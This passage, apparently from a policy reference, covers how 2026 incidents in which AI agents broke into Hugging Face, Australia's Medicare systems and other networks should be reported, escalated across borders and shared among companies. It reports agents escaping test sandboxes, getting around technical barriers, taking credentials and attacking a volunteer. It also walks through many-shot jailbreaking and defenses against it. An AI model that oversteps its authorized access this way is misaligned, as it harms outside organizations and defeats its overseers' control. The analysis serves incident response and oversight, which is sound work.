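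- Internal use of the model: yes.

The brevity is sensible for a first report, but the fields leave out the information a responder most needs. Nothing requires the developer to state the victim's country, whether the victim knows, which credentials the agents took, or whether other organizations have the same flaw. These omissions matter when an incident crosses borders. In October, months after the break-ins, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had affected any organization based in the EU, according to Newsit. The EU's rules do require some information about remedies. According to Regnier, a report must accurately describe the measures the company proposes. The Commission published a standard reporting template in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV.

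New York can improve its form without passing another law, because the State Senate's text allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident and plans for sharing it.

The authority that receives a report may pass it on, but nothing guarantees that it will reach another country. The Illinois General Assembly lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies as possible recipients. New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, without specifying whether these include foreign ones. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the victim is. A developer could therefore have to report an attack on an Australian agency to New York, and Australia would have no right to see the report. Neither state's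 law requires the developer to warn the victim.

Both states require large developers to name three contacts for inquiries from government bodies. These contacts could be very useful to a foreign agency that finds an AI agent in its network at night. But the states will leave the contact details out of their published lists of developers, so the agency would first have to know which state office to ask.

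The public will learn even less, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's first annual summary for its legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both will contain only anonymized, combined information about incidents. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could help another attacker. But the exemptions mean that public incident databases will have to keep relying on the press and on whatever companies choose to publish.

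A database built from news reports cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed, and it inherits the imprecision of the coverage. For DseWiki, ABC Color gives the researchers' count as 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents, Bénin Web TV reports more than 15,000 changes, and The Brussels Times reports about 18,000 messages. The figures may measure different things, but someone entering the case in a database has to pick one. The developer has the logs and can often say which agent acted, when it started and what it took. News-based databases are still worth keeping as a check on the companies, because outside researchers, not OpenAI, told the public about DseWiki.

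### US federal law and the White House accord

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out, according to Fischer and Presta. The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, but Fischer and Presta think it identifies no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. A developer that says nothing therefore runs little federal legal risk from the break-in itself.

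New York and Illinois can each let a developer comply with state law by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though no such federal law exists yet. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois's conditions are tougher because the federal rule would also have to require independent audits. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass something similar, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

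The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia, committed to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta describe no duty to report incidents among these commitments. An auditor might discover an intrusion that a company had missed or concealed, though possibly long after the event. Even then, a voluntary accord cannot make it unlawful for the company to keep the finding from the victim or a foreign government.

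### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach, but news accounts differ on what it decided about reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says Australia will make immediate reporting mandatory. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, describes a recommendation only to consider mandatory reporting.

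The prime minister's words support the first version. According to CNA, Albanese listed "mandatory AI company reporting" of cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour" among the recommendations. In the same sentence, he used the word "consideration" for a reform of the criminal law, not for reporting. The government therefore seems to have promised mandatory reporting, but companies do not yet have a duty to report. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, national standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies must notify the government, and the length of the reporting period remains unclear.

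If the eventual law follows Albanese's wording, it will cover far more than the US state laws do. The Medicare intrusion would count as a cyber incident even though the agent is not known to have reached patient records. "Misaligned behaviour", meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developer intended, is broader still and could include a model misleading a tester without affecting anyone outside the company.

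The government also plans a new AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, and it will consider a criminal offense for developers that fail to prevent serious harm by their models. The offense could discourage the reports that the regulator needs, because a company that reports an incident would be giving the regulator evidence against itself. The government seems aware of this. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, though how much will depend on the legislation.

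### Broad definitions and early warnings

The usual objection to a broad definition is that the authority will receive too many reports. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and a cautious legal department may report anything that could count. Officials then spend their time on harmless anomalies and may miss the theft of a model.

How serious this problem is depends on which events the law defines as incidents. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, so a duty to report each unauthorized entry into someone else's system would have produced three reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents of this sort. Even if each notification had led to a separate report, a modest team could have handled them over several months. A duty to report every *attempt*, or every instance of misaligned behavior, could produce far more reports. The law also needs to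 define what counts as a single incident. Otherwise, a company might not know whether to file one report for all 3,103 agents on DseWiki or one for each agent.

A workable rule would probably require a report whenever an agent enters another organization's system without authorization or a frontier model's weights are stolen, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This would cover the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases and leave out most strange behavior that stays inside a laboratory. It would also leave out some near misses, including failed attempts to steal weights, but companies can warn each other about those without a legal duty.

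Lawmakers can address the Frontier Model Forum's worry about hasty, unreliable reports by requiring companies to report in two stages. The company first sends a short early warning, stating what it knows, what it does not know and what the victim should do immediately. It sends a fuller report after it has investigated.

The state laws already contain parts of this arrangement. They require only a short statement at first and allow the developer to file an amended report if it learns more. Because the amendment is optional, a company can meet its legal duty with a few sentences and never correct them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 18 days to correct its mistaken assurance about credentials. A better rule would require a second report by a fixed date, and require the company to correct important errors sooner. The early warning should also go to the victim, because the victim has to change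 the passwords.

Early warnings will still include false alarms, and staff will have to review them. New York and Illinois fund this work by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If broader definitions bring in more reports, the companies whose models cause them will pay for the extra staff.

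## Deciding which incidents to notify to other countries

A national authority that receives an incident report has to decide whether to involve other countries. It can handle the incident at home, warn other countries so they can protect themselves, or ask them to act jointly, for instance by seizing servers that run a stolen model. This decision is called escalation, and the US state laws on incident reporting give officials no criteria for making it.

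*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, summarizes a proposal that Gomez developed with a larger team. Under the proposal, an assessor checks an incident against eight criteria in a fixed order. Governments have been making similar decisions about disease outbreaks and computer failures at banks for longer, and their rules for those cases offer a useful comparison.

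### Eight criteria

The criteria lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs coordination between countries. "Alert" means others need a warning. "Discard" means the incident leaves the international process, although the developer or a national authority may still have work to do on it.

1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor also records how confident they are. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays in the process while someone looks for more.
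2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national-security uses, and an assessor bound by such a law would apply the exclusion here. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own.
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? If so, the assessor escalates at once.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with a recent incident, the assessor adds the harms together and judges the group.
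5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it? The assessor picks from ten categories, such as privacy, financial loss and damage to infrastructure, and rates each harm on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category leads to escalation.
6. Does the spread of the incident call for help from abroad? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action in another country or if it cannot be undone. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
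7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates even though the incident itself has stopped.
8. Was it a near miss? The assessor sends an alert if the harm that someone averted would have reached level 4 or 5, and if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries.

The three triggers at step 3 matter most for security incidents, because they require no proof of harm:

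- A model has given someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in an AI system or a network of agents, correct it or shut it down.

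Gomez and Machado argue that these exceptions are justified because there is little time to intervene and any one party can see little of what is happening. If governments wait for a developer to prove that a theft of weights has caused harm, they may be waiting for evidence the developer cannot get.

The wording on weights does not cover every theft, and the theft at Fireworks AI would probably not have met the condition. An official who has just heard of a theft will find it hard to judge how dangerous the model is. An AI security institute that had already tested the model could make that judgment in advance by keeping a list of models whose theft always meets the condition.

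### Grouping incidents and judging what is permanent

The time allowed for linking two incidents at step 4 depends on what they have in common. The limit is about 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model or software component. It is about 60 days for a shared setting, such as the same way of deploying agents, and about 90 days for a behavior that appears independently in different models. The longer limits are there because it takes time to notice a pattern across several companies.

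Even a 90-day window may be too short for security work. One test case was a cluster of Russian influence operations that investigators connected only months or years after the incidents. The framework has no way to reopen an expired window when new evidence appears. It also groups incidents by features of the AI system rather than by attacker, so two thefts by the same gang from companies with different software might count as unrelated.

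The opposite problem arises when a pattern never ends. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal thinking in their conversations with ChatGPT. No single conversation would justify an international warning, but the group always spans national borders, so the criterion would always be met. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of bank supervisors, who accept a normal level of fraud and step in when losses rise above it. The same approach would suit the steady stream of attempts to steal passwords for AI services, because officials learn more from a sudden rise than from one more attempt.

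To assess permanent damage, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the wider effects on society. At each layer, the assessor estimates *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can reverse, as a number between 0 and 1. If the developer cannot regain control, *D* is 1 for that layer and the two after it, because the developer cannot repair a system it does not control. A developer whose weights have been copied and passed on is in roughly this position.

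Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so the assessor uses the worst value that fits the early evidence and revises it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where "quasi-option value" is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. An authority can lower a theft's rating the following week, but if it initially treats the theft as minor, it may lose its only chance to stop the stolen copy from spreading.

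### How the framework performed in its test

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and on altered versions of them, with these results:

- Escalate (five): a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, mass production of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and the deliberate poisoning of AI training data.
- Alert (two): an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work.
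- Discard (three): an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

Only three of the ten cases are clearly security incidents: the espionage, the exposed database and the poisoned data. The criteria worked well for the espionage, in which a group linked to China attacked critical infrastructure in several countries. The harm was severe and AI's role was well documented, so the case escalated at step 5. It did not meet a trigger at step 3 because Anthropic kept control of its model and disrupted the campaign.

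The Moltbook case was harder because the severity scale measures harm that has already happened. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours, so the case scored only 2 or 3, although a criminal who had found the same flaw might have caused harm at level 4 or 5. The case qualified for notification under the near-miss rule. Without that rule, no warning would have been sent about a serious weakness that other platforms might share.

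In the ricin case, nobody had established whether the accused had used an AI model, although the police and OpenAI held the evidence that could have settled it. The researchers discarded the case at step 1, then wondered whether they needed a "hold for investigation" status. Their rule already comes close to providing one, since it keeps doubtful incidents in the process while someone gathers evidence, so discarding the case looks premature.

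The result for the military systems is also hard to reconcile with the written criteria. The researchers discarded the case because of its military use, but step 2 as written excludes nothing. They estimated its severity at level 5, the highest in the sample. Under the written rule, it would have escalated and the count would have been six, two and two.

The bigger gap is that no case involved stolen frontier weights or an agent breaking into another organization's network. None of the ten incidents set off an immediate trigger in its original form, although the ricin case did when the researchers altered it to assume that a model had helped. The test therefore provides little evidence about the rules that matter most for the incidents of 2026.

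The researchers assessed the incidents themselves, using criteria they had written, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgments. They recommend exercises with officials and developers as the next step. The health rules have been tested more rigorously. In 2009 Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited 193 national offices to judge ten fictitious outbreaks, and compared their answers with those of an independent panel of experts. A test like that can show whether officials in different countries reach the same decision from the same facts, which they must do for an international rule to work.

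### The decision instrument for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are binding rules under which countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. Their second annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, is a one-page flowchart. In the 2005 text, countries must always notify WHO of any case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild-type virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype.

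Officials must also run some other diseases through the flowchart whenever they appear. The list in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. For these, and for any other event of possible international concern, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
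- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

According to a WHO briefing on the rules, a country must notify any event for which at least two answers are yes. The UK Health Security Agency's protocol also applies the flowchart to chemical and radiological events. Officials do not need to know the cause, because the flowchart covers events of unknown cause or source. This is helpful for AI incidents, because a government may know that something has entered its network long before it knows whether a company's AI agent or a foreign spy was responsible.

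According to slides by WHO (2023), national officials must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and then have 24 hours to notify. The 24 hours start from the assessment, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. If the same limits had applied to the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI had told its government on the day of discovery, Australia could have had a warning by 14 August, but OpenAI did not send its email until 10 September.

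If fewer than two answers are yes, the flowchart ends with the instruction not to notify "at this stage" and to reassess when more information arrives. This wording is better than "discard", which an official could easily take as permission to close the file.

### Counting clients: the EU's rules for banks

Banks and other financial firms in the EU report computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets thresholds for deciding which incidents are "major". An incident meets one threshold if it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved. Gomez and colleagues list further thresholds: a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU member states, and a cost above €100,000. To be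 major, an incident must also affect a critical service.

Numerical thresholds like these reduce disputes, because a bank can count its affected clients within hours. They work less well for a break-in by an AI agent. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare intrusion is known to have affected close to 100,000 clients. The theft of a model's weights may affect no clients on the day it happens.

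DORA's treatment of repeated incidents is easier to copy. Firms must check for recurring incidents every month and combine those that share a root cause over a rolling six months. That period is twice as long as the longest one in the eight criteria. An AI developer that already searches its old test records could do the same.

### The two 2026 incidents under both methods

Suppose OpenAI had told a US authority everything it knew about the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions on the day it discovered each one, and had updated the authority a month later. The results below come from applying the two methods to this scenario for this reference, and are not findings by WHO or by Gomez and colleagues. In the health questions, "public health impact" here means damage to the victim or the public, and "travel or trade" restrictions mean bans on a model or service.

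| Incident and date | Eight criteria, incident alone | Eight criteria, incidents grouped | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 20 July (discovery) | Escalate | Escalate | Notify |
| Hugging Face, 20 August | Alert | Escalate | Notify |
| Medicare, 11 August (discovery) | Escalate, on a worst-case estimate | Escalate | Notify |
| Medicare, 10 September | Discard | Escalate | Notify |

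On 20 July, OpenAI had just learned that its agents had reached the internet, attacked another company and stored that company's credentials. It could hardly have confirmed that day that it knew everywhere the agents had been and could stop them all, so the incident meets the trigger for loss of control. The assessment for a month later assumes that the agents were under control and that OpenAI knew roughly what its technical report later said. The known losses, mainly four private code repositories and five datasets, look like level 2 or 3. But the agents had gained administrator-level control of part of a company that distributes models to many others, and an attacker with that access might have tampered with those models. Because of that risk, and because Anthropic's models had also broken out of their tests by then, the incident leads to an alert under the near-miss rule.

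The assessment of the Medicare incident changes more as facts emerge. On the day of discovery, OpenAI did not have all the facts, and an assessor who assumed the worst would have had to allow for the permanent loss of private health data. By 10 September, OpenAI believed that its model had taken no credentials. The intrusion was over and the only known harm was in Australia, so an assessor who considered the incident in isolation would find no reason to escalate it or send an alert.

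That would be a bad outcome, because the criteria would give the US authority no reason to tell Australia that an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system. The problem is step 6, where the assessor counts the countries that suffered harm. In the Medicare case only one country did, while the developer and its records were in another. Gomez and colleagues recognize the general problem and recommend arranging contacts in advance for incidents that start in one jurisdiction and are discovered in another. It would also help to have a simpler rule of always notifying the government of the victim's country about an intrusion from abroad, and using the eight criteria to decide which other countries to notify.

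Grouping the two incidents changes the result, because together they involve harm in Australia and at Hugging Face, and confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. They share a behavior, since in both an OpenAI model got around technical barriers to finish its task, and the two entries were 23 days apart, within the 90 days allowed. However, an assessor could group them only if OpenAI reported the Medicare discovery promptly. As far as is known, nobody outside the company had both pieces of information until 10 September.

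The health questions lead to notification every time, because two yes answers are enough. In each case, an AI agent breaking into another organization was unusual, and there was either a real chance that it had reached systems in other countries or proof that it had. This makes the method good at producing an early warning, but it would not have helped the authority choose between a warning and a request for joint action. The method may also become less sensitive, because officials will at some point stop calling such break-ins unusual if they keep coming to light.

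Other assessors could reasonably fill in some cells differently, especially the one for Hugging Face on 20 August. The conclusion that waiting a month made the Medicare decision worse seems more robust. OpenAI was wrong about the credentials, so an authority that had discarded the case on 10 September would have needed to reopen it. The health rule's instruction to reassess is therefore worth copying.

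### False alarms and missed incidents

A sensitive rule produces more warnings that turn out not to matter. Step 6 of the eight criteria could produce many of them, because confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation however small the harm is. If two of the 15 systems that ran the harmful software from Anthropic's model were in different countries, step 6, read literally, would require international coordination. A minimum severity, perhaps level 3, would prevent this without affecting the immediate triggers.

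The EU's financial supervisors faced the same difficulty when they wrote the DORA thresholds. They changed their draft so that an incident counts as major only if it affects critical services, and adjusted the client and counterpart thresholds to reduce the reporting burden, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on Draft RTS on Classification of Major Incidents* (2024).

In health, WHO employs people to filter weak signals. It says that in an average month its staff detect about 1,000 relevant signals, pass 40 to its emergency program and record 35 new events. About ten lead to a posting on an information site for national offices, and five lead to a public notice. So roughly one signal in a hundred reaches other governments in this way. A similar system for AI would have a low threshold for telling a central team about an incident and a higher one for telling every country, but no such team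 exists.

The harm from a false alarm or a missed incident also varies greatly between incidents. A false alarm about a software flaw may waste a few engineers' afternoon. After too many, they will ignore the next message, and Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can damage confidence in the whole process. But if governments miss a theft of model weights, they may not get another chance to contain it. It therefore makes sense to send warnings even on weak evidence, clearly labeled as uncertain, and to require more certainty before requesting disruptive joint action such as shutting down a service. Thefts of dangerous models and losses of control are exceptions to this higher requirement, since joint action may be useless by the time anyone is certain.

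### Who can answer the questions

Early on, usually only the developer can tell whether its model was involved, whether the weights have left its systems and whether it still has control. It is also the company with the most to lose from disclosing this. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. In the espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected the incident, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not check its main claims.

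Developers know much less about the damage an incident causes. Services Australia could say what its files contained, and only Hugging Face could say which of its customers were exposed. Sometimes neither the developer nor the victim has the records. In the Moltbook case, the platform's owner held the access logs that would show whether a criminal had got in before the security researchers did.

No single company can see most patterns across incidents. A developer can tell when the same component fails twice in its own systems, but only a body that receives reports from several developers can notice that their agents have started to misbehave in the same way. Some links will not appear even in those reports. In the Russian influence cluster, three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found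 the connections.

Step 6 also involves judging whether a country can cope alone, which is almost impossible in the middle of an emergency. In health, countries report on their own capacities every year, so before an outbreak begins WHO has some idea of which ones could cope. For AI incidents, an official in Washington would have to guess, or call to ask, how many people in another country could examine an agent's logs.

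## Sharing incident and threat information among companies

A company that spots an attack can warn its rivals the same day, without waiting for a government to decide which other countries need to know. The warning is useful to them because someone who finds a way to manipulate one company's model will probably try it on the others, and many developers run the same server software. But a warning also reveals the sender's weaknesses to competitors, and litigants or regulators may later obtain it.

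### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange security information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and poisoned training data.
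- **Threats:** attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The incidents of 2026 fit these categories only partly. "Threats" means attacks on AI models, such as attempts to steal weights, and does not obviously include an attack *by* a model on someone else. A developer could still share what such an attack revealed about its model's hacking ability.

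The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients can use shared information. These include training a model to resist an attack, testing it for the same weakness, improving monitoring, and preparing for a similar incident. All nine concern safety or security, so a company that learned of a flaw in a rival's model could not use it in a sales pitch.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, but it has not publicly explained how. The narrow scope of sharing probably helps, because competition authorities worry mainly about rivals exchanging prices, output and business plans, and a jailbreak reveals little about any of these. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive. If a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking, they also learn how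 far its research has advanced.

A year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. These results are self-reported, and the Forum does not say how many items members shared or how much faster they fixed anything. It also describes no specific fix that an outsider could check.

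Members of the Frontier Model Forum may also be warning one another about campaigns to copy their models through adversarial distillation. A marketing article, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect such campaigns by Chinese companies.

### From one company's discovery to another's defense

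When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies, according to its announcement of the agreement. It does not identify the jailbreaks. But a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, is a good example of how a warning can travel:

1. Anthropic's researchers notice that a model becomes easier to manipulate if the user fills a very long prompt with invented conversations. In each one, an assistant answers a dangerous question, and the model tends to continue the pattern.
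2. The researchers find that the technique also works on other companies' models.
3. They brief other developers in confidence before publishing.
4. Another developer tries the technique on its own model. (Under the Forum's agreement, testing is a permitted use.)
5. That developer adds a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a defense of this kind cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

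The last two steps are hypothetical examples of what a recipient could do. The warning contained a technique and some advice about defenses. It did not have to include customer data or details of how Anthropic trains its models, which makes this kind of information relatively easy to share.

### Flaws that have no clean fix

Software companies have a standard procedure for such warnings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a repair (often about 90 days), and publishes the details once users can install the fix. This procedure suits the flaw in the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026, because the server's maker can repair the code and other users can update their copies.

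Withholding details until a flaw is fixed works less well when the flaw is in a model. Anthropic tried training its model to refuse many-shot prompts, but this only delayed the problem, since longer prompts still got through. Its prompt filter worked better, but attackers can keep trying, so even a 2% success rate may be enough for a patient one. The flaw may therefore never be fixed completely enough to make the details safe to publish. A reasonable compromise is to agree on a publication date in advance, describe the technique in general terms and withhold the most effective prompts.

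It is also less clear whom the finder should tell. One jailbreak may affect a dozen developers, and a developer that hears about it early has a working attack on its rivals' models. A developer that has publicly released its model's weights cannot update the copies already in use, though the companies running them can add their own filters.

Public incident databases also have to allow for the risk that an entry about an attack may show other attackers how to repeat it. Entries about accidents can usually go online immediately. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity issues.

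### How sharing centers work

In industries with many companies, such as banking and health care, companies often share information through their industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership organization. A member that suffers an attack sends the details to the center. The center's analysts remove the member's name, compare the attack with other submissions and warn the other members. Competitors can then learn from the attack without finding out which company was hit.

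Messages also carry markings that limit further sharing, usually from the Traffic Light Protocol. Only the individual recipients may see a "red" message. Recipients may share an "amber" message with colleagues and clients who need it, and a "green" message with the wider security community but not the public. A "clear" message can go to anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a similar three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests.

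Markings that limit who may receive a message can slow warnings to other countries. An American company that receives a message marked amber about a flaw in AI software could warn its Australian clients, but it would have to ask the sender before passing the message to an Australian agency that is not a client. Members can avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand that the center may pass urgent warnings to certain foreign CSIRTs.

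The case for a center devoted to AI is that existing information-sharing centers each serve one industry. A weakness in a popular model can affect banks and hospitals at the same time, and a bank's center may have nobody who can interpret an AI agent's logs. The US AI Action Plan called for an AI center, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Companies can already report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency voluntarily, using a playbook that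 CISA (2025) published for its partners in industry and abroad.

There is little good evidence on how well sharing centers prevent attacks, partly because a prevented attack leaves few traces. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness, but these rankings are only informed opinion. Participation is better documented, and some of the figures are discouraging. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed a federal program through which companies and agencies automatically exchange threat data. The number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the amount of data they shared by 93%. One reason was that a major federal contributor had stopped sharing. The program is not an ISAC, but an AI center could easily be just as dependent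 on a few contributors, since a few large developers hold most of the useful information.

### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal for sharing information about AI incidents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched the previous week (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026; THE Journal, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*, 2026).

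SAFE would bind only organizations that choose to join, and a member that missed a deadline would break a membership rule, not a law. Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that provide hosting, cloud services or testing. Including testing companies improves on the US state laws, which require only developers to report. If a contractor such as Irregular joined and saw a client's agent break into a real business, it could have to file its own report with SAFE.

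Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. Unlike the state laws, SAFE would cover incidents that cause no death, injury or enormous damage. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would therefore have to report a break-in even if it believed its agent was in a simulation, as in Anthropic's three cases.

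Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

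During the confidential phase, SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies. Members would preserve prompts, logs, credentials and records of what the agent did. Reviewers' questions would include whether a partner's mistake had undermined the safeguards. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, THE Journal lists measures such as blocking internet access by default and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do.

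If OpenAI had been a SAFE member during the Medicare case, and the deadlines had run from 11 August, when OpenAI discovered the incident, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 17 August. The preliminary public report would have been due on 10 September, the day OpenAI actually sent Services Australia its first email. OpenAI might have found a legal reason to postpone publication, but its delay in warning the victim would have been harder to explain.

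The alliance says it modeled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but SAFE would give companies less protection than pilots get and ask them for more evidence. Pilots send NASA confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes, and US regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Axios notes that SAFE offers no such safe harbor. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared an AI agent's records to a plane's flight recorder, but flight recorders mainly help official accident investigators, who have legal powers.

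The full draft is public on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still invited comments on it in early September, when the Linux Foundation took over governance of the alliance. The alliance has continued to grow, but GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced that the software company had joined on 19 October, did not mention SAFE. The exchange therefore still appears to be a proposal. Its biggest weakness is that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic were not members in August.

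### Antitrust and confidentiality

Rivals who meet regularly to exchange information can break competition law even if they never discuss prices. ProMarket makes this point about Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large firms share technical data and have access to an advanced AI model that outsiders cannot use. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside AI companies that cooperating on safety will attract regulators' attention. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, acting head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, said his team talked "every single day" about AI companies' information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

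In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information, shields them from some lawsuits and keeps commercial information they give the government confidential. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities* warned that the uncertainty could discourage sharing. Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that companies consult an older policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in the meantime. In February 2026 Congress renewed the law retroactively, but only until 30 September 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Such a short renewal makes it hard for companies to plan a permanent exchange around the law.

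The law's protection covers information about cyber threats, such as the address of an attacker's server, but probably not a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, which the Forum's agreement covers. Because it is a US law, it also can't protect a company from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

The White House accord of September 2026 might help, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord could work as an antitrust waiver. That seems optimistic, because a voluntary accord does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. One lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is very different from agreeing to slow down, and companies would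 be wise to discuss the two in separate meetings.

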